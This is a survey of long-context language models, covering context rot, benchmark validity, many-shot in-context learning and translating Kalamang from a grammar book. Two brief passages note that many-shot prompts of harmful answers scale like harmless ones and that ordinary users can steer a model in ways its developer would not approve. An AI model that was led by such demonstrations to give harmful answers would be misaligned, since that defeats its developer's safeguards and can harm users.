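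GraphWalks scores also rose, which suggests that the improvement goes beyond one kind of puzzle. On BFS at a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored about 40% in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 68.1%, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June, scored 79.4%, according to the website Agentpedia. Mythos 5 scored higher on BFS at 256,000 tokens, with 91.1%, though it also had a smaller network to search. On the parents task at a million tokens, it scored 97.5%.

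### Context rot and its possible causes

Hong and colleagues at Chroma studied context rot, the decline in performance as inputs get longer, in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. All of these models are now old, and newer ones have clearly improved, but the experiments are still useful because they kept the question the same while changing the amount of text around it. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models struggle with long prompts, but it also published its code so that others can check the results.

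Hong and colleagues ran the needle tests at eight input lengths, with the needle in eleven different positions. Performance fell as the text grew longer, and it fell faster when the wording of the question and the needle was less similar. The models could answer the same questions in short texts, so the questions weren't too hard.

Another experiment used questions about a user's past conversations with a chat assistant. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens, and shortened versions with only the relevant parts averaged 300. Every model did much better on the short versions. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates, although both were there. Letting models reason before answering improved their results on both versions, but they still did better on the short ones.

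Of the proposed causes, distraction by similar text has the best evidence. Hong and colleagues added sentences that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, such as one about the best writing tip from a college professor. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

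The attention calculation is a plausible explanation. Suppose a relevant token has 1,000 times the weight of each irrelevant one before the model converts the weights into shares of the total. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token gets half of the total. Among a million, it gets about 0.1%. A sentence similar to the relevant one reduces this share far more than an ordinary sentence does, because its tokens may weigh almost as much as the relevant ones. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to separate the weights more sharply, so this arithmetic doesn't make failure inevitable. Hong and colleagues don't explain the mechanism.

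In *UNREAL*, Ginsburg (2026) tested removing distracting text before a model answers. The system selects relevant passages using the model's own internal representations, without changing its weights. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 24.83%. On LV-Eval, a set of long-document questions, the score at 256,000 tokens rose only from 49.97% to 54.66%. Irrelevant text evidently caused many of the NoLiMa failures, but removing it also shortens the prompt, so this result can't separate distraction from length. Three quarters of the NoLiMa answers were still wrong, either because the system selected the wrong passages or because the model couldn't make the connection.

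Evidence is mixed on whether the position of information in a prompt affects how well a model uses it. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference between eleven positions for the sentence a model had to find (the "needle"), despite a common concern that models neglect material in the middle of a prompt. In a separate test, they asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. The models most often put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Position may matter more when a model has to keep its place in a sequence than when it only has to find a sentence.

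A third possible cause is that models get little training on long inputs. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, describes the extreme case of a model that accepts a million tokens but was trained only on sequences of 4,000, and so probably can't use most of its window. The Qwen models in the Chroma study were a milder case, because the researchers had used YaRN to extend the models' windows from 32,768 tokens to 131,072. Subquadratic, by contrast, trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens. Savant's high RULER score at four million tokens fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model also uses a different form of attention.

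One of Chroma's findings fits none of these causes well. All 18 models found the needle more easily when the surrounding sentences were shuffled than when they formed a coherent essay. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a misplaced sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay.

### Do the tests predict useful work?

When Anthropic announced Opus 4.6, it described the model's MRCR score as "a qualitative shift in how much context a model can actually use". A few months later, it was phasing out the test in favour of GraphWalks. It objected that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long context, and that finding specific items in a text matters less than applying what the text contains.

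The choice of benchmark can change which model appears better at using a long context. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on MRCR at 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. On GraphWalks BFS in the longest range, it scored 58.6%, up from 41%. One user in the review found long-context coding much improved and had worked at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without trouble. Another had shown each new model an unpublished story of 160 kilobytes, or about 40,000 tokens, in which the characters lie to one another, and found that Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently.

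This evidence suggests that a model can score much lower on MRCR and still do better elsewhere. But two satisfied users are weak evidence, and Anthropic had a reason to play down a test on which its new model did worse. The lower score may also reflect different inference settings. Opus 4.6 could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, and thezvi understands that its high score depended on a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 did not support.

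Anthropic's objection to distractors is also too strong. Many real documents are near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract, monthly reports with the same headings, or logs from fifty runs of the same program. Finding what the third draft said about termination is the same kind of task as answering an MRCR question. GraphWalks is no more natural than MRCR, since few people need to search a list of random codes, though following references from one file to another is a similar task.

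Realistic tests don't give a clear answer either. In Subquadratic's comparison of five models, Savant and GPT-6 Luna have the two highest scores on AA-LCR but the two lowest on Fin-RATE, a test of financial work by agents (52.2% and 46.4%). Gemini Hydrogen is last on AA-LCR but second on Fin-RATE, with 59.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost equals Sonnet 5.5 on AA-LCR but trails it by 11 points on a software engineering test. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and financial work and software engineering both need skills besides reading. Still, AA-LCR alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among these models for financial work.

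Low scores on these tests are probably more informative than high ones. A model that can't find the right draft among eight will be unreliable on any job that includes that step, but finding it doesn't mean the model can do the rest of the job. None of these tests directly measures how well a model learns a task from hundreds of demonstrations in the prompt, which is a different use of the context window.

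### Effective context length for a named task

*Long Context Benchmarks* quotes a rule of thumb that a model's effective capacity is 60% to 70% of its advertised window. The survey's own figures for GPT-5.4 on eight-needle MRCR v2 show why any fixed percentage is unreliable.

| Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 97.2% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% |
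| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1,000,000 | 36.6% |

The score was also above 90% on shorter prompts. For this task, a user who needs 90% can therefore rely on GPT-5.4 up to about 64,000 tokens, and one who needs only 75% can go up to 256,000. Prompts of 600,000 to 700,000 tokens fall in the range where the model scores 36.6%.

A practical definition has to name the task and a success rate fixed in advance. For a given model and inference configuration, the effective context length is the longest tested input at which the model reaches that rate on the task, provided that it also does so at every shorter length tested.

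Suppose a company wants a model to list every clause in its supplier contracts that allows a price increase, and it can accept missing one clause in twenty. It collects 200 that its lawyers have already identified. It first gives the model each clause with only a page or two of surrounding text, to check that the model can recognise it. It then places the same clauses at varying positions in growing amounts of other contract text. The extra text should come from the company's real contracts, because these contain the near-matches that cause most trouble, such as clauses that forbid a price increase.

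If the model finds 98% of the clauses at 50,000 tokens, 97% at 200,000 and 88% at 500,000, its effective context length for this task is 200,000 tokens, even if its window holds a million. With 200 clauses, chance alone typically moves a result near 95% by about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between 98% and 97% could easily be chance, but the fall to 88% is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The company should also count the clauses that the model lists wrongly, since a model could find all 200 by listing every clause in the contracts. The company can then process its contracts in batches of up to 200,000 tokens, and repeat the test when it changes the model or the reasoning settings.

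## What can a model learn from hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt?

A context window of a million tokens can hold thousands of short training examples. In sorting texts into dozens of categories, a prompt with that many examples can raise a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points over a prompt with ten. The gains are smaller and less reliable on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and on some tasks adding examples lowers accuracy. Much of the benefit seems to come from the model finding examples in the prompt that resemble the question it is answering, though reasoning models may also learn methods from worked solutions.

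According to *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Agarwal and colleagues named the many-shot regime in 2024 and showed substantial gains from putting hundreds of examples in the prompt. Later work has measured how quickly the gains grow and where they stop.

### How the error falls as examples accumulate

One way to measure learning from a prompt is to look at the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 if the model is certain of the right answer, 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. On many tasks the error follows a power law,

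error = C × n^(−a)

where n is the number of demonstrations, C is the error with one demonstration, and a determines how fast the error falls. Anthropic found this pattern in Claude 2.0 on a selection of harmless tasks, and a very similar one when the demonstrations were of harmful answers.

The table works the formula through for C = 4 and a = 0.5, which are illustrative values and not measurements.

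| Demonstrations | Error | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88% |

With a = 0.5, the error halves whenever the number of demonstrations quadruples. The first 15 additional examples add 35 percentage points, while the last 768 add only 10. A model with a window of 2,000 tokens might have had room for the first two rows of the table, and only if the examples were short. The error falls much more slowly when a is smaller. If a is 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many examples.

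On a real task the error can't fall to zero, if only because some labels are wrong or debatable. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, therefore add a constant to the power law, giving C × n^(−a) + K, where K is the error that remains however many examples the prompt contains. They compare this with their own curve, which they derive from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. They assume that a language model already knows many tasks and uses the examples to work out which one the user means.

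Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to the user's unusual way of labelling complaints and 99% to a more common way. The right answer has a probability of 80% under the user's scheme and 40% under the common one. Each example is twice as likely under the user's scheme, so it doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99. After three examples the odds are 8 to 99, and the probability of the next right answer has risen only from 40% to 43%. After ten examples the odds are 1,024 to 99, and the probability is 76%.

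In practice, each further example seems to add less evidence than the one before. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, 400 examples would carry only twice as much evidence as 100. The probability still follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising steeply. The rise looks sudden on a chart that spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples equally. A user who sees no improvement after ten examples therefore can't conclude that five hundred would be useless.

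Arora and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language and fitted four types of curve to the results, all about equally well. The curves differed more when the researchers fitted each one to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average value for the Bayesian curve, 6.2% for the power law, and 11.4% for a power law with an extra parameter. A short trial may therefore predict fairly well how a long prompt will perform, at least in a setting this simple.

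### Sorting requests into dozens of categories

The clearest gains are in classification. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used five collections of short labelled texts, such as questions to a bank sorted into 77 categories ("lost or stolen card", "top up failed"). Examples averaged 21 to 27 tokens. They filled the prompt with randomly chosen examples, repeated each test with ten different random selections, and limited the model's answers to valid category names.

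The main models were versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open-weight model. One had the original window of about 4,000 tokens, and another was trained further to extend the window to 80,000. The table gives the best accuracy each version reached with randomly chosen examples, regardless of how many it was given.

| Collection | Categories | 4,000-token window | 80,000-token window |
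|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% |

The two versions differ in their weights as well as their windows, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the window. Testing only the 80,000-token version avoids this problem because its weights stayed the same throughout. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five collections. This makes sense for tasks with many categories, since ten examples can illustrate at most 10 of the 77 kinds of banking question, while a thousand give about 13 of each.

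Stronger models gain less, because they need fewer examples to do well. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the best models of 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose but levelled off early. In these runs the models could answer with any text, and accuracy improved partly because they gave fewer category names that didn't exist. A much shorter prompt listing the 151 names would probably have achieved that part of the gain.

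For tasks with only two or three possible answers, even a hundred examples may be too many. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, asked five small open models whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that covered each possible answer generally worked as well as a longer list, or better. The models had almost certainly seen this task in training, so they had little left to learn from the prompt.

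Longer outputs leave room for fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues also tested summaries of chat conversations, where an example takes about 168 tokens, and found that quality kept improving up to at least 250 examples, but only slightly. The best score, on a measure of similarity to a human summary, was 79.8 for the short-window Llama 2 and 81.2 for the 80,000-token version.

### Choosing and arranging the examples

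When a prompt had room for only a few demonstrations, developers chose them carefully. A common method is to search the training set for the examples most similar to each new question. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments on Banking-77, this beat random choice by 51.5 percentage points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Searching helps less with 1,500 examples because a random set of that size already includes about 20 from each of the 77 categories, while a single random example rarely comes from the right one.

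*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested example selection more broadly, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets for translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. The methods were choosing similar, varied or difficult examples, and arranging examples from easy to hard. With 64 examples in the prompt, these methods did significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and some of those successes were probably luck. Choosing varied examples worked most often, in 7 of 54 comparisons.

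A randomly chosen set of examples can also be reused at the start of every request, so the provider can cache it. Selecting new examples for each question would prevent this.

The order of the examples matters less in a long prompt than in a short one, unless they are sorted by category. When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled 1,000 examples, fewer than half as many answers changed as when they shuffled 10. But when they grouped the examples by category, accuracy on Clinic-150 fell by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. An example seems to be most useful when the model processes it near examples from other categories. Sorted examples are an easy mistake to make, since a company's records may well come out of its database in that order.

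A small share of wrong labels does surprisingly little harm. Baek and colleagues replaced the answers in some examples with answers from other examples, and performance held up as long as fewer than a quarter of the examples were wrong. Beyond that it fell noticeably, most of all in translation from English into languages such as Bemba and Ewe. The models had learned little of these languages in training, so they had to rely more on the prompt.

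Many users will run out of examples long before they fill the context window. Baek and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 additional examples for each task and kept the half that the model rated higher. Adding these to the real examples raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score by about 5%, from 0.574 to 0.601, though a prompt with only generated examples did worse than one with only real ones. At peak performance, the real and generated examples together filled less than 3% of the two-million-token window, so for these tasks it had little advantage over a window of 100,000 tokens.

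### When more examples make a model worse

In several experiments, performance peaked at a certain number of examples and then declined, whereas the power law describes an error that always falls. Ou and colleagues tested small open models with up to 1,024 examples. On a yes-or-no reading test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered 78.0% of the questions correctly with 256 examples, 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. Between 256 and 512 examples, its score fell from 48% to 23% on one set of maths problems but rose from 15% to 46% on another. On five of the seven test sets, 1,024 examples required more memory than the researchers' hardware had.

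Their remedy is to vary the number of examples from question to question. The software adds examples in batches, most relevant first. After each batch, it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, and it stops at the first clear yes or no. With Qwen2.5-7B, this did better than every fixed number of examples on all seven test sets. But the method also picks the most relevant examples for each question, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from varying the number.

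Length itself seems to be part of the problem. When Baek and colleagues ran out of examples, they repeated the ones they had until the window was full. The copies added no new information or mistakes, yet performance generally began to decline once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the window, which is half a million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found much steeper declines in some models. On a group of mainly maths, science and logic tasks, Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.4% with 64,000 tokens of examples and 18.6% with 128,000. With the longer prompts, it often repeated itself in loops. It also gave the number of ways to choose two items from nine as 42, though it had correctly calculated 36 with shorter prompts. Qwen2-72B, a model of similar size, scored 48% at both lengths. Zou and colleagues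 suspect that Llama had too little training on very long inputs. If so, the decline reflects context rot in a particular generation of models, and newer models, which handle long inputs much better, can probably use more examples before their performance drops.

### Does the model learn the task or look up the answer?

A thousand examples could help a model by showing what kind of answer the user wants, supplying a near-copy of the new question, or teaching a method the model didn't have. All three would raise accuracy, but only a new method would give the model a new ability that it could use on problems unlike those in the prompt.

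Some of the gain comes from showing the model the expected answer format. On the yes-or-no reading test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20% without examples and 54% with eight. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of its answers without examples must have been correct but in a form that the scoring software rejected.

A November 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al.), shows the same effect outside language. The researchers gave video generators an invented rule for changing a picture's colours. The new red value was 255 minus the old blue value, green stayed the same, and the new blue value was the old red value plus 128, wrapping around to zero after 255. With the full rule in the written prompt but no examples, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of 32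 prompt layouts. Showing only a finished picture, without the original, helped nearly as much as showing both. A finished picture alone can't reveal how old colours map to new ones, so most of the benefit must have come from seeing what the result should look like.

Four examples did better than one in 28 of the 32 layouts, and a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in the error. Hochlehnert and colleagues take a sharp drop in error after one example as a sign that the model has recognised a task, and a gradual decline over several as a sign that it is learning one, though they note that the shape of the curve can't establish which is happening. They used at most a handful of examples and leave open what hundreds would do. On some tasks the model did best with two or three examples, and with more it began to blend elements of different ones.

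#### Evidence for look-up

In the sorting tasks, most of the benefit beyond learning the format seems to come from looking up relevant examples. A language model normally processes each example using all the earlier ones, so it could in principle build up an understanding of the task as it reads. To prevent this, Bertsch and colleagues divided the examples into blocks and altered the attention calculation so that each block could draw only on itself, its near neighbours and the first block. Only the new question at the end could draw on everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to reach 95% of normal performance. With blocks of fewer than 10, performance was close to zero, so an example does need some others nearby. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them greatly raised accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a long prompt helps mainly because it is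 more likely to contain relevant examples.

The experiment shows that examples don't have to build on one another across a long prompt. It doesn't fully rule out learning, because the model could still draw on hundreds of examples at once when it answers the new question and combine them into something like a general rule.

Zou and colleagues tested look-up more directly by removing examples. For each new question, they deleted either the 10% of examples most similar to it or the 10% least similar. They then divided the accuracy without the least similar examples by the accuracy without the most similar, so accuracies of 80% and 64% would give a ratio of 1.25. A ratio well above 1 means that the model depends on close matches. The ratio was high for nearly all the classification tasks. It stayed higher for these tasks than for others when the researchers replaced the deleted examples with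 dissimilar ones from the same category, so the loss of a category from the prompt can't explain the result. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, with 64,000 tokens of examples to choose from, using only the most similar 10% worked about as well as using the whole set.

For maths, summarising and most of the logic tasks, the ratio was close to 1. Zou and colleagues call these "all-sample learning" tasks because they think a model has to understand all the examples to do the tasks well. But the ratio would also be close to 1 if the examples made no difference, which may be the better explanation for some of these tasks. Some gained little when the researchers filled the prompt with different examples instead of duplicates.

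#### Evidence for learning

Worked solutions give better evidence of learning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 128 problems, each with its reasoning written out. A geometry solution can be 30 times as long as a banking question, so a prompt can hold far fewer of them. Models without a reasoning mode, including the large Llama 3.3 70B, often got worse as the number of solutions grew. Reasoning models did better. The table shows the share of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, a small open reasoning model.

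| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Detective stories | Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

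Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose seven points, all between 64 and 128 examples, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per problem than with 16 examples. GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry but improved steadily on questions about detective stories, where Qwen3-14B got slightly worse. These results are much less regular than those for sorting tasks, and they give no reason to expect a reasoning model will always benefit from more examples.

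Chung and colleagues tested whether the models used the solutions by keeping every geometry problem and its answer but replacing all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made no difference to Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B did slightly better. With 128 examples, the change lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. Chung and colleagues see this as direct evidence that models learn procedures from the examples.

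The effect is small, however. The percentages are consistent with a test of 479 problems, on which the differences would be 12 problems and 6, few enough that they could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B kept most of its improvement after the swap, rising from 57.6% to 65.8% even with solutions unrelated to the problems, so the reasoning in the examples didn't produce that gain.

Look-up fails on these tasks, which is stronger evidence. When Chung and colleagues filled the prompt with the problems most similar to the new one, models did worse than with the least similar problems or an unselected set. On Banking-77, the most similar examples gave the best results. Two geometry problems about a triangle inside a circle may look alike but need different methods, so a model that copied the nearest solution would often go wrong. The reasoning models' gains from unselected examples must therefore come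 from something else, possibly from learning a method.

Another explanation is that the examples lead a model to use methods it already has. A model's own solutions worked better as examples than the dataset's solutions, even when the researchers deliberately chose solutions the model had got wrong. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own style of reasoning easier to follow. But a model can hardly learn a new method from its own failed attempts, so these examples probably work by bringing out existing ability. The advantage was smaller for the stronger model, Qwen3-14B, which made better use of the dataset's solutions.

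For sorting tasks, the order of the examples matters less as their number grows, but for reasoning tasks, the results from five random orders spread further apart as Chung and colleagues added examples. This is what we would expect if each solution affected how the model takes in the next, as in a course of lessons. Arranging the examples so that the subject changed gradually raised GPT-5.2's geometry score with 64 examples from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 examples, the same method added only 0.2 points, so order does not matter more with more examples in every model.

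### When a prompt can replace fine-tuning

Bertsch and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, using the same training examples and the same base model, Llama 2. They tested full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which needs less computation and trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. When examples were fairly scarce, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than LoRA. On most of the datasets, LoRA never matched prompting, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On Clinic-150, the dataset with the most categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting when given the same number of examples.

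These results are two years old and come from a model with seven billion parameters and a window of at most 80,000 tokens. A million-token window holds over ten times as many examples, which should favour putting examples in the prompt. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results levelled off early, which suggests that a strong model wouldn't need the extra examples for a task this simple. The comparison also covers only classification, so it gives little guidance on tasks such as writing in a house style or solving a new kind of problem.

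Cost depends mostly on how often the user repeats the task. A thousand Banking-77 examples take about 27,000 tokens. At the November 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, processing them costs about 22 cents without a cache and about half a cent with one. A bank that sorts a thousand questions in quick succession would pay five to six dollars in total for the examples, too little to justify fine-tuning a model. For a million questions it would pay about $5,500, and a small fine-tuned model that needs no examples would probably be cheaper. Sending only the 20 examples most similar to each question, without a cache, would also cost about half a cent per question. This may be just as accurate for a sorting task, where the closest matches help the most.

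Fine-tuning doesn't always remove the need for long prompts, either. Uzunoglu and colleagues found "context addiction", so a company that fine-tunes a model on questions with relevant documents attached should expect to keep supplying the documents afterwards.

Many users can't fine-tune the model they want because its developer doesn't offer the option. For them, a long context window helps considerably with tasks that have many categories or conventions that a short instruction can't cover. Suppose a company has 2,000 labelled complaints and can use a leading model only through its prompt. It could set aside 200 complaints as a test and compare a prompt that only defines the categories with prompts that add 20, 200 and 1,800 examples in random order. If accuracy stops rising at 200 examples, the rest only add cost. If it is still rising at 1,800, collecting more labels is probably worthwhile.

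Teaching through the prompt is also easy to undo. When the company merges two departments, it can relabel the examples and the next request will follow the new scheme, whereas a fine-tuned model would need another round of training. The same convenience limits what a developer can control by withholding the weights, because any customer with ordinary access can change a model's behaviour with a few hundred examples, including in ways the developer would not approve.

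## Can a model learn a language or a set of rules from a book in its context?

Unlike demonstrations, which show a model what to do in particular cases, a grammar book or technical manual also explains general rules that the reader has to apply to new cases. With a whole grammar book in its context window, a model can translate short sentences in an unfamiliar language about as well as a person who studied the same book. But most of that ability comes from the book's vocabulary and example sentences rather than its explanations. Models can also follow explicit rules without examples, but they make more mistakes as the number of rules grows.

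### Translating Kalamang from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. It has almost no presence on the web and no close relative with many speakers, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. The linguist Eline Visser described it in a grammar of about 500 pages, then worked with Garrett Tanzer and others on a test called MTOB ("machine translation from one book"). A model receives the grammar, a word list and about 375 pairs of translated sentences, and has to translate new sentences into or out of Kalamang. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that many models of the time couldn't take in the whole book, so the researchers also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

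Tanzer provided the human comparison himself. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then worked on the translations over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the Internet for reference.

The test is scored with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. A word with the wrong ending earns partial credit, while a correct translation in different words may score poorly. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from English into Kalamang, a language model scored 45.8 in the original benchmark and Tanzer scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar in its context, scored 59.1.

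Google made this result part of its case for long context windows. In February 2024 Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini's Kalamang was similar to that of a person learning from the same material. But Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that Gemini fell short of the human. Whether Gemini matched the human may depend on the direction of translation, or on whether the translations are scored by chrF or by human ratings. Google's ratings came from the human learner, who judged his own translations as well as the model's.

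Gemini's two-point lead means little, and "similar" is a fair description of the scores. The test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and when Shaw and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the margin of error was about three points.

### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences. Visser's includes the sentence "bal se sor=at na ma se nan=i koyet", with a label for each part and the translation "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." The labels show that "bal" means dog, "sor" means fish, "=at" marks the object and "na" means to consume. A reader can learn these four vocabulary items and see that the verb follows its object without reading the surrounding explanations.

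Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the examples and word pairs (about 18,000 words) from the explanations (about 81,000 words). They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested it on 100 sentences. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for word order, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

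| Material in the prompt | Length (words) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

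The model translated into English as well with only the book's examples as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more cleanly with their labels. The model did worse with only the book's explanations than with a word list about a ninth as long.

The explanations still doubled the score compared with no material, probably because they mention many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues counted how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt, and this count predicted the scores well, whether or not the prompt contained explanations.

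Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang rose from 11.0 to 43.7, so it did learn to translate from its prompt. But the results give no sign that it learned grammar by reading the rules and applying them. They also weaken the case that it needed a long window, because for translation into Kalamang, a prompt with five examples for each word, picked by a search program, scored higher than the whole book with less than a hundredth of the text. As in the sorting tasks of the previous section, much of the benefit seems to come from looking up similar cases.

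Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, Gemini had to label the parts of Kalamang words. It got 45.4% right with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations. It got 46.1% with the examples and a short list of the language's features, such as its word order. The researchers conclude that models can use grammatical information in a suitable form, though a gain of 0.7 points is weak support for this.

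GPT-4.1, a stronger model, showed a similar pattern. Shaw and colleagues measured a chrF of 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The 1.5-point gain from adding the grammar to the sentence pairs is within the margin of error.

Shaw and colleagues then tested Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but few digital resources, using a grammar book of more than 300,000 tokens. The test sentences were longer and more natural, such as one about a toad that changes its skin colour. On one set, GPT-4.1 scored only 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. A linguist with the dictionary and grammar scored 19.3, so matching a human who has learned from one book is evidently a low standard when the sentences are difficult.

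### Following rules without examples

Petty and colleagues dispute the idea that models can't use descriptions of a language. They removed the example sentences altogether and gave models only rules and vocabulary. Each rule shows how to build the same phrase in two languages. For English and Japanese, one rule might be:

verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

With the word pairs I/watashi wa, the box/hako wo and open/akemasu, "I open the box" becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". In the experiment, a program invented both languages, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The program also produced the correct translation, which let the researchers count exact matches instead of giving partial credit.

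GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about as many as it takes to describe a human language, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference, but GPT-5 had more trouble when verb endings had to match the subject. When the models made mistakes, they most often chose the wrong word, invented one or left one untranslated. They seem to have had more difficulty finding words in a long vocabulary than rearranging a sentence.

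These results are compatible with those of Aycock and colleagues. Petty and colleagues used a newer model and gave it complete, unambiguous rules, while Visser wrote for linguists who can interpret technical prose. A model may be able to apply a precisely stated rule yet fail to extract that rule from a chapter on verb endings.

Training can improve this skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model dictionary entries, sentence pairs and short grammar passages for a range of languages. They rewarded it for translations with a high chrF score, so it had to learn on its own how to use the material. They left Kalamang out of the training, and the model's chrF score for translating into Kalamang still rose from 25.6 to 34.6.

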